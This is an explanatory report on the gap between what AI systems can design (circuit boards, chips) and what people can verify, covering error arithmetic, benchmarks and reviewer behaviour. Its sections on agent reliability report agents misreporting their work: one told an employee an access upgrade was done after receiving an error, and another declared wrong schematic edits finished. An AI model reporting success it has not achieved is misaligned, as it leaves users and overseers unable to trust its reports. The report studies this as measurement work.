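# The verification gap in AI-generated engineering work

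## What is the verification gap, and where does the ninety percent figure come from?

The verification gap is the difference between what a person can get an AI system to produce and what that person can confirm is correct. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter in a language they cannot read has this gap, as does someone who asks for a circuit board without knowing electronics. The board is harder to check, because a faulty circuit can look exactly like a sound one on screen, and the usual way to find out is to pay a factory to build it.

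In September 2026, a participant in an online discussion of AI circuit-board design summed up the problem by writing that AI can do such work "90% of the time", that the rest can be rough, and that a person who cannot do or verify the task "won't know the difference". The commenter had run an AI-assisted design through the automatic checks, ordered the boards, and soldered on a few unusual parts by hand, and the boards worked as designed. They were breakout boards (small boards that bring a component's pins out to where a person can reach them) for drone video equipment, and the commenter called them ridiculously simple compared with professional work.

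The discussion followed the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI said the model can lay out a printed circuit board in KiCad, an open-source board-design program. The evidence was a video. Quilter, which sells rival layout software, wrote in *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026) that the video condensed a run of just under three minutes into 15 seconds and contained no evidence of whether the finished board works as intended.

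The ninety percent figure is a rule of thumb. The commenter offered it as a description of AI in general, and did not count boards or define success. Actual scores exist, but they measure other things. *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026) reports a score of 69.3% for Astra on the electronics benchmark EEBench. That score combines technical performance with cost, so it is not the share of designs that were correct either. The second half of the remark would still hold if the true figure were 70 or 99 percent.

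### Error rate, detection rate and escapes

The phrase "90% of the time" conflates how often the output is wrong, how often anyone notices, and how much harm the unnoticed errors do.

The *error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong, whether or not anyone notices. Measuring it requires a person or a test that can identify the wrong ones. *pcbGPT* (2026), which describes a system for generating schematics from plain-language requirements, used a human grader to label the circuits that did not work. Most users have no grader, so the success rate they see is the share of outputs in which they noticed nothing wrong, and it depends partly on how well they can spot faults. If a tenth of the designs are faulty, a person who spots half of the faulty ones will report that the AI gets 95% right, and a person who spots none will report 100%.

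The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a given check finds. It depends on both the check and the kind of error, so the same check can be excellent for one kind and useless for another. An *escape* is an error that passes every check and reaches fabrication or use.

Other participants in the September discussion also described design errors they had missed. One had Claude Opus 4.8 design a circuit that shows a stored picture on a monitor, did the routing by hand and had the board made for $6. The board had one error that nobody had caught, which the owner fixed by soldering on a wire. Another participant, who had designed boards for more than fifteen years, had an AI model design a light-up earring. The pads for the battery holder had two mistakes, so the owner got the manufacturer to substitute a different holder and built up an undersized pad with solder.

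Both were escapes, and both were cheap, but other escapes are expensive. Srinivasan, Turnbull and Pearce (2026), in *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test*, mention the 2025 recall of a line of Medtronic ventilators over failing capacitors on the circuit board, and a Ford recall over a battery junction box whose board could short and overheat. They give these as examples of ordinary board faults that reached production, not as failures of AI design. An error rate doesn't show whether the faults in the wrong ten percent are cheap or expensive.

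How serious an error is also depends on the owner's skill. The monitor circuit needed only one wire to fix because its owner could work out where the wire should go. An owner who couldn't would have been left with a dead board and no hint of whether the fault lay in the design, the soldering or the software.

### People who do not check and people who cannot

In its strict sense, the verification gap concerns people who lack the skill to check AI output. An engineer who approves an AI-drawn schematic after a glance could have found the fault, and more time, a checklist or a stricter manager might help. None of these would help someone who cannot read a schematic. The forum remark is about that person, while surveys of how often people check AI output mostly concern people in the engineer's situation.

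*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that students can safely delegate work to AI only to the extent that they can independently verify its output. That ability seems to come from knowing the subject rather than from general self-awareness. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) cites a study in which people's own reports of how well they monitor their thinking did not reliably predict how much they trusted generated output. Their evaluation of the output depended heavily on whether they had enough domain knowledge to judge it.

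Someone without that knowledge might look for other cues, such as a contractor's nervousness or a messy drawing, but AI output offers few. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model can give a physically invalid answer as fluently and confidently as a valid one. *EDA Bench*, a benchmark of board-designing agents, describes the hardware version of this problem, in which a project looks plausible but fails electrically.

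There is no sharp line between people who can check the work and people who can't, because the same person may be able to check some parts of a design but not others. A beginner can compare the manufacturer's drawing of an LED with the pads on the layout to see whether the four pins match, but may have no idea how to check a radio antenna. Checking also takes effort. One participant in the forum discussion was designing a computer around an old 68k processor with AI help, and planned to re-derive all of the timing analysis personally before trusting it. That is nearly as much work as doing the analysis from scratch, and a busier person with the same skills might not do it.

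*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) defines the "Measurability Gap" in terms of cost, as the gap between what AI agents can execute and what humans can *afford* to verify. This covers skilled people who have run out of time as well as people who lack the skill. *IACDM* (2026), a paper on software development, uses "verification gap" to mean the gap between what a model generates and what the model itself can verify. This report is about the limits of human verification.

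### When checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than producing it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. An unreliable AI is still usable for a task like that, because wrong answers can be spotted and discarded almost instantly.

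The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* compares how hard tasks are to do with how hard they are to check. A completed sudoku is trivial to check. A website can take a team years to write, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. At the far end of the range, anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a population takes years. Early commercial AI was concentrated in chat, images and short pieces of code, which Catalini and colleagues attribute to people being able to verify such outputs in seconds. People who learned to trust AI on these tasks may trust it too readily on work that is harder to check.

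A circuit board sits at several points on the range at once. Whether a light comes on is as checkable as a sudoku. Whether the board will survive a hot car is closer to the diet. Take an example that came up in the September discussion: when its 5-volt supply disappears, a circuit must keep its processor alive for another 20 milliseconds so that it can save a reading. The obvious answer is a capacitor, which stores charge. Suppose the processor draws 5 milliamps and tolerates a drop of one volt. The capacitance it needs is current times time divided by the permitted drop:

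$$C = \frac{I\,t}{\Delta V} = \frac{0.005 \times 0.020}{1} = 100\ \text{microfarads}$$

The design specifies a 100-microfarad capacitor, which is correct on paper. But a ceramic capacitor can provide much less than its marked value when there is a voltage across it. If the real figure is 50 microfarads, the processor gets only 10 milliseconds of power and loses the reading. The schematic looks normal, and the board starts up and runs. The fault appears only when the power fails at the wrong moment, and the owner then sees a missing reading.

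Checking a design is hard partly because the checker has to establish that no fault remains, which means covering every temperature, load, supply voltage and part tolerance that the device will meet. Confirming a fault that somebody has pointed out is usually quick, such as by measuring the capacitor at 5 volts. The person who designs a board can often make checking easier by staying with circuits they know to be safe, but the person who receives it has to check whatever circuits it contains.

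Preparation can make a task easier to verify. The *Asymmetry* essay observes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases does the same for code. A test rig that cuts the power a thousand times, at both high and low temperatures, would do the same for the capacitor, but somebody has to know that the rig is needed.

### How a circuit board gets made

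A board begins as a requirement, such as running for a year on a coin cell and reporting the temperature by radio. Someone turns this into a *specification*, which states what the design must do, and chooses parts that can meet it. Each part has a *datasheet*, the manufacturer's document giving its pins, its limits and the components it needs around it. The *schematic* shows which parts the circuit has and how their pins connect. The *layout* sets where each part sits on the board and where the copper tracks run. Every part also needs a *footprint*, the pattern of pads and holes that it solders to, and this is where the earring's mistakes were.

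The layout files go to a fabricator, who makes the bare board, and then to an assembler, who solders on the parts. In the next step, called *bring-up*, somebody applies power for the first time, loads the software and finds out what works. The complete product is then tested against the original requirements.

Srinivasan and colleagues describe tests at nearly every stage. Who can read the result changes from one to the next.

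| Stage | Usual check | Example of an error it can show | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Comparison with specification and datasheets | A regulator too weak for the radio | Someone who can read a datasheet |
| Schematic | Electrical rules check (ERC), simulation | Two outputs driving the same wire | Software, for inconsistent connections; an engineer, for a wrong circuit |
| Layout | Design rules check (DRC), comparison with the schematic | Tracks too close together, a missing connection | Software, for whatever rules someone has set |
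| Bare board | Probes that test the copper connections | A broken track | The fabricator |
| Assembled board | Cameras or X-rays | A rotated or badly soldered part | The assembler |
| Bring-up | Power, measurement, software | No supply voltage, a part that overheats | Anyone, for a dead board; an engineer, for the cause |
| Use | Tests of the whole product, then service | Failure in heat, under load or with age | The user, perhaps years later |

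ERC software looks for inconsistent connections in a schematic, and DRC software tests a layout against spacing, width and manufacturing rules. Neither program has access to the requirement the design is supposed to meet. The fabricator and the assembler compare the physical board with the files they received, so if the design is wrong, they will build it as specified.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which concerns AI-produced research results, separates the *claim* (what the author states), the *artefact* (what the tool runs on) and the *verdict* (what the tool reports). A sound tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but no tool covers the step from claim to artefact, so a verdict can be correct and still be about something other than the claim. These terms also fit engineering work. For a circuit board, the claim might be "this will run for a year on a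 coin cell", the artefact a layout file and the verdict "no DRC errors". That verdict could be correct even if the board drains its battery in a week.

Someone who cannot read a datasheet or a schematic can act on the verdicts in the middle of the table but cannot judge what they leave out. They can first check the design themselves at bring-up, after paying for the board. Quilter says most electrical mistakes come to light at power-on, but that is late to find them. Srinivasan and colleagues note that a flaw missed at one stage raises the cost of later stages, and even a flaw spotted early usually means rebuilding the board. Companies use people to cover the gaps. Posch observes that most boards have to satisfy several independent engineers and pass stringent tests before a production run. A person at home who designs a board with a chatbot and sends it straight to a fabricator skips that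 step, possibly without knowing that it exists.

### How a chip gets made

A digital chip also starts from a specification, but its design remains text for much longer. Engineers write *register-transfer level* code (RTL), which resembles a computer program and describes what the circuit does on each tick of its clock. They simulate it with a *testbench*, code that feeds inputs to the design and compares its outputs with the expected ones. They also use *formal verification* to prove mathematically that the design satisfies some properties for every allowed input. Software then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections. Other software places the gates and routes the wires, with repeated adjustments until every signal arrives in time. The finished layout goes to a factory.

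Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, describe this flow as a chain of handoffs, in which the receiving tool or engineer must decide whether to accept each result. For instance, if an AI agent optimises a netlist, an equivalence check compares the new version with the old, and the layout stage rejects the new one if they differ. The agent's own report of success is not enough, and neither is an earlier pass on a different version, because a correct netlist paired with outdated timing constraints can still produce a chip that misses its timing.

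Chip designers can use simulation to inspect any internal signal before anything physical exists, which board designers often cannot do. Reading those signals takes training, however, and a testbench finds an error only if its inputs trigger the error and the resulting output differs from the expected answer. If the person who wrote the expected answers misread the specification, a wrong design can pass. After manufacture, engineers lose most of this access. They can test the chip through its pins and any test circuits they built in, but they cannot solder a wire across a mistake inside it. Some faults have a software workaround. The others need a *respin*, a new manufacturing round to correct a design error.

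## What does ninety percent correct mean for someone who cannot check?

Suppose an AI system produces a hundred board designs and ten of them are wrong. Someone who cannot check designs accepts all hundred, and ten bad ones go to the factory. A check lowers that number by however many bad designs it finds. With an error rate $p$ and a detection rate $d$, the share of all designs that escape is

$$\text{escapes} = p(1-d)$$

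Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same expression for people who check AI-written drafts. The owner of a design may have a slightly different question, which is how likely the design is to be wrong given that it passed. If the check never flags a correct design, it removes a share $pd$ of the designs and leaves $1-pd$, so

$$\text{wrong share of accepted work} = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

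For an error rate of 10%, the formulas give:

| Detection rate | Bad designs that escape, per 100 | Designs accepted, per 100 | Wrong share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 95 | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 91 | 1.1% |

The figures in the last column still apply if the owner asks the AI to redo the rejected designs and runs the new ones through the same check. Someone with no skill and no tools has a detection rate of zero, so one in ten of the boards they pay for is wrong.

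### What false alarms cost

Real checks also flag correct designs. If a check flags a share $f$ of them, the wrong share of accepted work becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{(1-p)(1-f)+p(1-d)}$$

Suppose a check catches 90% of faulty designs but also flags 20% of correct ones. If ten of a hundred designs are faulty, it flags nine of those and 18 of the 90 correct ones, so two thirds of its 27 warnings are false. The owner accepts the other 73 designs, of which one, or 1.4%, is faulty.

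An engineer can review the 27 flagged designs and keep the good ones. Someone who cannot read a schematic has to throw them all away, pay an engineer, or ask the AI to fix them, which may break a design that was fine. They might also start ignoring the warnings, which brings the detection rate back to zero.

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. If 10% of designs are wrong, flagging designs by coin toss catches half of the errors on average, but it also rejects half of the good designs, and 10% of the accepted designs are still wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a checker who rejects everything detects every error.

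That paper models a check as a noisy measurement. An error shifts the reading upward, and the checker flags any reading above a threshold. If the shift is two standard deviations, a checker who accepts false alarms on 5% of correct designs finds 64% of the errors, and one who accepts them on 20% finds 88%. To find about 90% with 5% false alarms, the checker needs enough evidence to raise the shift to three standard deviations. In the model, this evidence can come from an automated checker or from human skill multiplied by the number of inspection steps. Someone with no relevant skill gains nothing from more inspection steps, because the product stays at zero.

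### Many decisions in one design

So far the 90% has applied to whole designs. If it applies to each part of a design, the whole does much worse. Take a board with seven parts, such as a power supply, a processor and a radio. If the AI gets each part right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all seven are right is

$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48$$

A small board can easily involve fifty decisions about part values, pins and footprints. To get all fifty right 90% of the time, the AI needs an accuracy per decision of $0.9^{1/50}$, or about 99.8%. With 99% accuracy per decision, only 61% of boards would be right.

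*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how language models carry out long tasks, turns the formula around. If each step succeeds with probability $a$, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate $s$ is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln a}$$

With 99% accuracy per step, a model's chance of finishing a task falls below half at 69 steps, and with 99.5%, at about 139. This half-point gain hardly shows on a benchmark of short questions, but it doubles the length of task the model can handle.

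These formulas assume that errors are independent, accuracy stays constant, and the system never repairs a mistake. The same study found that accuracy changes during a task and that models may correct themselves.

If errors cluster, many more boards can be right than the 48% expected when errors are independent. Suppose the AI misreads the supply voltage in one design out of ten, chooses all seven parts for the wrong voltage, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Each part is then right 90% of the time, and so is the whole board. But if no two faults ever fall on the same board, seven parts with a 10% error rate spoil 70% of the boards. So 90% accuracy per part is compatible with anything from 30% to 90% of boards being right. The 99.8% requirement is safer to use, because fifty decisions that are each wrong 0.2% of the time can spoil at most 10% of designs, however the errors are distributed.

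*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running AI agents, treats independent compounding as a useful baseline that nobody has confirmed as a law. It says outcomes tend to be either fine or badly derailed. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, published by Forethought, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, had suggested that agents fail at a constant rate during a task, like decaying atoms. He withdrew this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton found that the failure rate falls during a task for every model examined.

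The choice of curve matters most for very reliable work. If an agent could complete half of the tasks that take a human expert ten hours, a constant failure rate would give it 99% reliability on tasks of up to about nine minutes. With the curve that Hamilton fitted, the limit would be about half a minute. With another curve that fits the data about equally well, it would be ten minutes. Ord concludes that nobody really knows how long a task AI agents can do with 99% reliability.

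### When the system corrects its own work

If the AI finds and fixes half of its errors, its accuracy per part rises from 90% to 95%, and the seven-part board is right 70% of the time. If it fixes nine errors in ten, the board is right 93% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that broke a task into the smallest possible steps, corrected errors along the way, and completed more than a million steps without a mistake. But the paper takes the definition of a step as given. A board design does not come divided into such steps, and many design decisions have no quick test.

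To correct an error, a system must also act on the evidence it has. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI annotator to read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch their errors in time.

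Trying again helps with only some errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates systematic errors, which recur across attempts, from idiosyncratic ones, which vary. Gaps in a model's knowledge are systematic. If errors are independent and each attempt is right 90% of the time, a majority vote of three attempts is right 97% of the time. But if the model always makes the same mistake about a chip's pinout, voting won't correct it. *LEAD* (2026) found that on long puzzle tasks, being consistently wrong on a single step made success nearly impossible, even with majority voting.

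### How a better model can let more errors through

A lower error rate can also make people check so much less carefully that more bad designs get through. Suppose a model gets 10% of designs wrong, and a wary reviewer finds 80% of the bad ones. The share of all designs that are bad and pass review is 0.10 × 0.2, or 2%. If a new model gets only 5% wrong, but the reviewer relaxes and finds only half of the bad ones, that share rises to 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%.

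These figures are invented to show that the reversal is possible. Escapes rise only if the share of errors the reviewer misses grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. If the error rate halves, a reviewer who used to find 80% of errors would have to fall below 60% before more errors escaped. The reversal cannot happen to someone who never found any errors, because halving the error rate also halves their escapes. That person could still be worse off if the improvement in the model leads them to stop paying an engineer.

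Theoretical models suggest that reviewers may relax as AI improves. In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, more accurate AI reduces people's incentive to make an effort. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which keeping reviewers vigilant costs more as errors become rarer. Experiments are needed to show whether real reviewers relax enough to outweigh the benefit of more accurate AI.

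Relaxing is not always a mistake. Lijo models a reviewer who keeps checking until another minute is no longer worth the time. In one example, an error that is present takes five minutes to find on average, and an escaped error costs ten hours. The reviewer spends about 12 minutes on each draft when 10% of drafts are wrong, and about 9 minutes when 5% are. The detection rate falls from 92% to 83%, and 0.85% of drafts escape in both cases. A better model saves the reviewer time without making the results any cleaner, until its error rate drops below 0.85% and checking stops being worthwhile. (In a variant where the reviewer stops at the first error found, a better model lets slightly more through.)

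The larger danger in this model is a reviewer who overestimates the AI. If 10% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes only 1% are, the reviewer checks for less than a minute and misses the errors in 8.5% of drafts.

Lijo tested the effect of such a belief on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial briefs against company filings. The true error rate was 30%. When told this, the reviewer checked every brief and let no wrong figure through. When told that the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, a detection rate of about 25%. The experiment used a single AI model with the costs of checking written into its prompt, so it is not direct evidence about people.

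The total number of escapes also depends on the volume of work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications after AI speeds up development, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half. The same would be true of someone who orders three times as many boards because designing them has become easy.

### What a reported percentage counts

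A score of 90% can describe several quite different results.

| What the 90% counts | What it may mean for a board |
|---|---|
| Whole designs, one attempt each | Nine designs in ten are right, on tasks like those in the test |
| Parts or decisions | 48% of seven-part boards are right, if errors are independent |
| Tests passed, or partial credit | Every board could fail one test in ten, and none might work |
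| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | A single attempt succeeds 37% of the time, if all tasks are equally hard |

The best-of-five score is especially misleading for someone who cannot check, because they would have to pick out the attempt that worked. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, notes that researchers defined this kind of score for tasks such as programming, where good tests can identify a working attempt.

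Even a count of whole tasks depends on what counts as passing. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined AI agents' code changes that had passed the automatic tests of a popular programming benchmark. METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three software projects review 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, and a maintainer can reject code that works. Still, the tests were clearly easier to pass than the maintainers' review.

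Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes benchmark tests so closely tied to one solution that they can fail other correct ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. With those tasks removed, the agents' measured accuracy was significantly higher.

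### Why an average says little about one task

Two AI systems can both score 90% in different ways. System A gets each task right nine times out of ten. System B always gets the same 90% of tasks right and always gets the other 10% wrong. Someone who knows nothing about which group their task is in faces a 10% risk of a wrong design with either system. But System B will get their design right every time or wrong every time.

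τ-bench introduced a measure that separates the two. *Pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks, while the older *pass@k* is the chance that at least one does. For a task with success probability $\theta$ and independent attempts,

$$\text{pass}^k = \theta^k, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-\theta)^k$$

Over five attempts, System A has a pass^5 of 59% and a pass@5 of nearly 100%. System B scores 90% on both.

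Real models differ in this way too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times.

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks passed all 20 times | Passed sometimes | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
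| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average. Kimi-K3 solved far more of the tasks at least once, which is useful to someone who can recognise a success. Astra repeated its successes far more dependably, but it also repeated its failures. Running the same job twice and comparing the results does not reveal a mistake that the system makes both times.

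The type of task also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of retail attempts and 8% of car-insurance attempts, so its overall average of 32% describes neither. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar split for GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. Likewise, someone whose simple AI-designed breakout boards all work has learned little about whether the same AI can design a radio.

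The failures in the business tasks were also hard to see. Li and colleagues looked at 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and found that 85% had ended cleanly, with a final message and no open question. In one case, the agent tried to upgrade an employee's access to an internal system, received an error, and told the employee that the upgrade was done. A user who judged by whether the agent appeared to finish would have caught 15% of the failures. A user who also checked that the agent had tried to change something and that its last tool call had returned no explicit error would still have caught only 33%.

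Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency separately from accuracy by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Their consistency score for a task with success rate $\theta$ is $(2\theta-1)^2$, which is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails and 0 if it passes half the time. System A would score 0.64 and System B would score 1. Consistency stayed low across the models. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success, improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. The researchers add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant, whose output a human reviews, but unacceptable when it works alone. A human who cannot judge the output cannot review it, so the assistant is in effect working alone.

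Published scores often omit consistency. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only the single-attempt success rate, too often from a single run. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for maintaining industrial equipment, adopts pass^k on the grounds that repeated tries are impractical in industry, but by default it reports $k=1$, which is the ordinary average.

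An owner could instead try to measure the error rate on their own kind of board. Lijo gives the standard rule that after $k$ outputs with no errors, one can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below $1-0.05^{1/k}$. Ten good boards in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, and it takes 29 to show that the rate is below 10%. Those boards also have to be similar to the next one, and someone has to test them well enough to know they were good.

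## How often are AI-designed circuit boards and devices wrong?

Published error rates for AI-designed circuits range from about 10% to 100%. Much of this range comes from differences in the tasks, the age of the models and how strictly each test defines a correct design. The main figures come from four benchmarks: *pcbGPT*'s own evaluation tasks, *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026), *EDA Bench*, and EEBench, whose September results Posch reported.

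| Test | Who runs it | What the AI has to produce | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pcbGPT's tasks | A German university and the sensor maker Bosch Sensortec | Schematics for 20 tasks | 90% of runs correct (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| HWE-Bench | Researchers at two Chinese universities | Schematics for 300 tasks | 8.15% of designs correct (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| EDA Bench | Anonymous researchers | Complete boards for 35 tasks | 4.58%, with partial credit (GPT-5.5) |
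| EEBench | The developers of atopile, a board-design tool | Various electronics design work | 69.3% in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), 83.9% in November (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

### Schematics

The pcbGPT evaluation comes closest to a measured ninety percent. Its 20 tasks range from a two-part filter to a 28-part vehicle tracker, and each has a reference circuit. Four models attempted every task five times, for a total of 400 runs. A run counted as correct only if its circuit matched the reference in parts, values and connections, with some allowance for optional parts and interchangeable pins.

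GPT-5.3-Codex did best, with 90% of its runs correct. It got every basic and easy task right, along with 91% of the medium runs and 72% of the hard ones. A human expert also graded all 400 circuits and judged that 8% of GPT-5.3-Codex's did not work, compared with 28%, 35% and 44% for the other three models. The automatic comparison slightly overstates the error rate, because it rejected ten circuits that the expert considered working and accepted none that the expert had rejected.

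The average doesn't reliably predict how a model will do on any one circuit. GPT-5.3-Codex got a 32-part sensor with a long-range radio right in all five attempts, but it got a 23-part sensor that connects to CAN, the network that cars use internally, right in only one of five. Larger circuits still failed more often overall. Across the 20 tasks and all four models, the correlation between the number of parts and the failure rate was 0.86.

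The 8% is also what remained after pcbGPT ran an electrical rules check on each circuit, had a second AI agent review it, and had the first agent try to repair whatever they flagged. The evaluation covers only the circuit drawing. A board still needs a layout, which can introduce more errors.

For a broader test, Qiu and colleagues collected 300 open-hardware projects, from consumer gadgets to aerospace circuits, and rewrote their descriptions as clearer requirements. They also supplied 2,914 machine-readable datasheets. Six models then had to divide each project into modules, choose the parts, connect them and join the modules into one circuit.

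Each design then went through two kinds of check. A static check compared the connections with rules the researchers had written for that project. A dynamic check ran the circuit in LTspice, a program that calculates how voltages and currents change over time, and looked for short circuits, excessive voltages and readings outside set limits. The models averaged 71.84% on the static checks and 58.65% on the dynamic checks. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the six, got only 8.15% of whole designs right, and four of the others got between 4% and 5.2% right.

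These percentages cannot all be shares of the same designs unless a correct design had to meet some further requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.73% on the static checks and 67.92% in simulation, and if those were shares of designs, at least 45% of the designs must have passed both. The two figures may instead count individual checks, which could easily produce a gap this large between them and the share of correct designs. A design with a 78% chance of passing each of ten independent checks passes all ten only 8% of the time.

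Two problems make the 8% uncertain. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can have many correct designs and that no single rule covers them all, so their rules may reject some circuits that would work. They also write that most models did better in simulation than on the static checks, but their tables show all six doing worse.

Results varied by type of circuit. Industrial circuits did well on both checks, averaging 83% and 82%. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because these circuits rely on standard connections that appear often in the models' training data. Internet-connected gadgets, which are popular hobby projects, passed 75% of the static checks but only 45% of the simulations.

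### Complete boards

*EDA Bench* goes further and requires a finished board. An AI agent receives a prompt, a working copy of KiCad, a circuit simulator and web access, and has to rebuild one of 35 public open-hardware designs. The designs range from a small USB connector board to large boards that carry a computer module.

The grading software finds a board's external connectors, follows the copper between them, simulates signals at the connectors and compares the board's behaviour with what the task requires. The board's appearance does not affect its score. A board can earn partial credit, but a severe fault such as a short circuit caps its score. In the overall score, the hardest boards count five times as much as the easiest.

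| Agent | Boards that the grader could read, out of 35 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 31 | 1.24% |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 35 | 2.79% |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 11 | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 21 | 4.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 1.13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0% |

At medium effort, GPT-5.5 produced a project for every task that KiCad could open, but it scored under 3%. A check that tested only whether the projects opened would have passed all of them.

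Even the best run produced no board with full marks, so its error rate was 100% if anything less counts as wrong. This follows from the average scores. If a perfect board earns one point, the four medium boards earned 0.55 points in total, the twelve hard boards 0.85, and the other nineteen 0.35. Each total is below one, so no group could include a perfect board.

The researchers tested the grader on the original human designs, which all scored 100%, and on deliberately broken versions, none of which scored above 15%. It also gave full marks to a USB board whose connectors they had renamed. But every test board was an original or an edited copy of one, so these tests do not show how the grader would score a working board with a different design. Some of the low scores could therefore be unfair, though many of the recorded faults, such as connector pins that lead nowhere, would be faults in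 any design.

The agents also seem to have relied heavily on finding the original projects online. In six further runs without web access, OpenAI's models produced no readable boards. The researchers say these runs don't fairly measure what an agent could do from memory, because they had set up the prompts and tools for agents with web access. Still, a person who wants a new device may have no original for the agent to find.

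An agent's claim that it has finished is also weak evidence that its work is correct. *Cua-Bench*, a test from Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and evaluating AI models, gave an agent 25 schematic-editing tasks in KiCad, which the agent operated through the screen as a person would. The agent ran out of steps on 16 tasks and declared the other nine finished, but five of those nine were wrong. The four it got right each changed a single part of an existing schematic. The test also included 16 tasks that required building a schematic from scratch, and the agent failed all of them. Agents that write design files directly don't have to work a mouse, so this result is better evidence of how agents report their work than of how well they design.

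### Scores for newer models

EEBench has results for much more recent models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%, with a margin of ten points either way. Posch puts that score in roughly the same range as Claude Opus 5's, though Astra was cheaper and faster. In a November snapshot of the results, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 83.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3%. Fable's score falls within Astra's margin, so the difference between them could be noise.

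AI board design has clearly improved over a longer period. Posch recalls that Hackaday, the website that published the article, tried language models on board design in 2024 and concluded that people might as well do all the work by hand.

EEBench comes from the team that develops atopile, a tool for describing circuit boards as code that was designed with AI agents in mind. One of the developers wrote in the September forum discussion that they had wanted to find the best model for atopile's own agent. The developer also said that atopile supplies most of the benchmark's tooling, including the simulations, the electrical checks and a solver that tests whether the parts' values stay within their limits. Another participant dismissed the benchmark as an advertisement.

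The developers benefit if AI board design looks useful, but they also have a good reason to rank the models accurately, since they need to pick one for their product. The larger problem for someone who can't check designs is that the models were working with specialist tools. A chatbot asked to design a board may not have a constraint solver.

Like Astra's score, the 83.9% is not the share of boards that were correct, because a model can gain points by becoming cheaper while making just as many mistakes. The benchmark also covers many kinds of work besides turning a schematic into a routed board.

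### The devices that Anthropic and OpenAI made

In November 2026, two AI companies published evidence from physical devices. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) describes a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. Claude designed all three, and the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says the models it was testing a little over a year earlier could not reliably lay out a circuit board.

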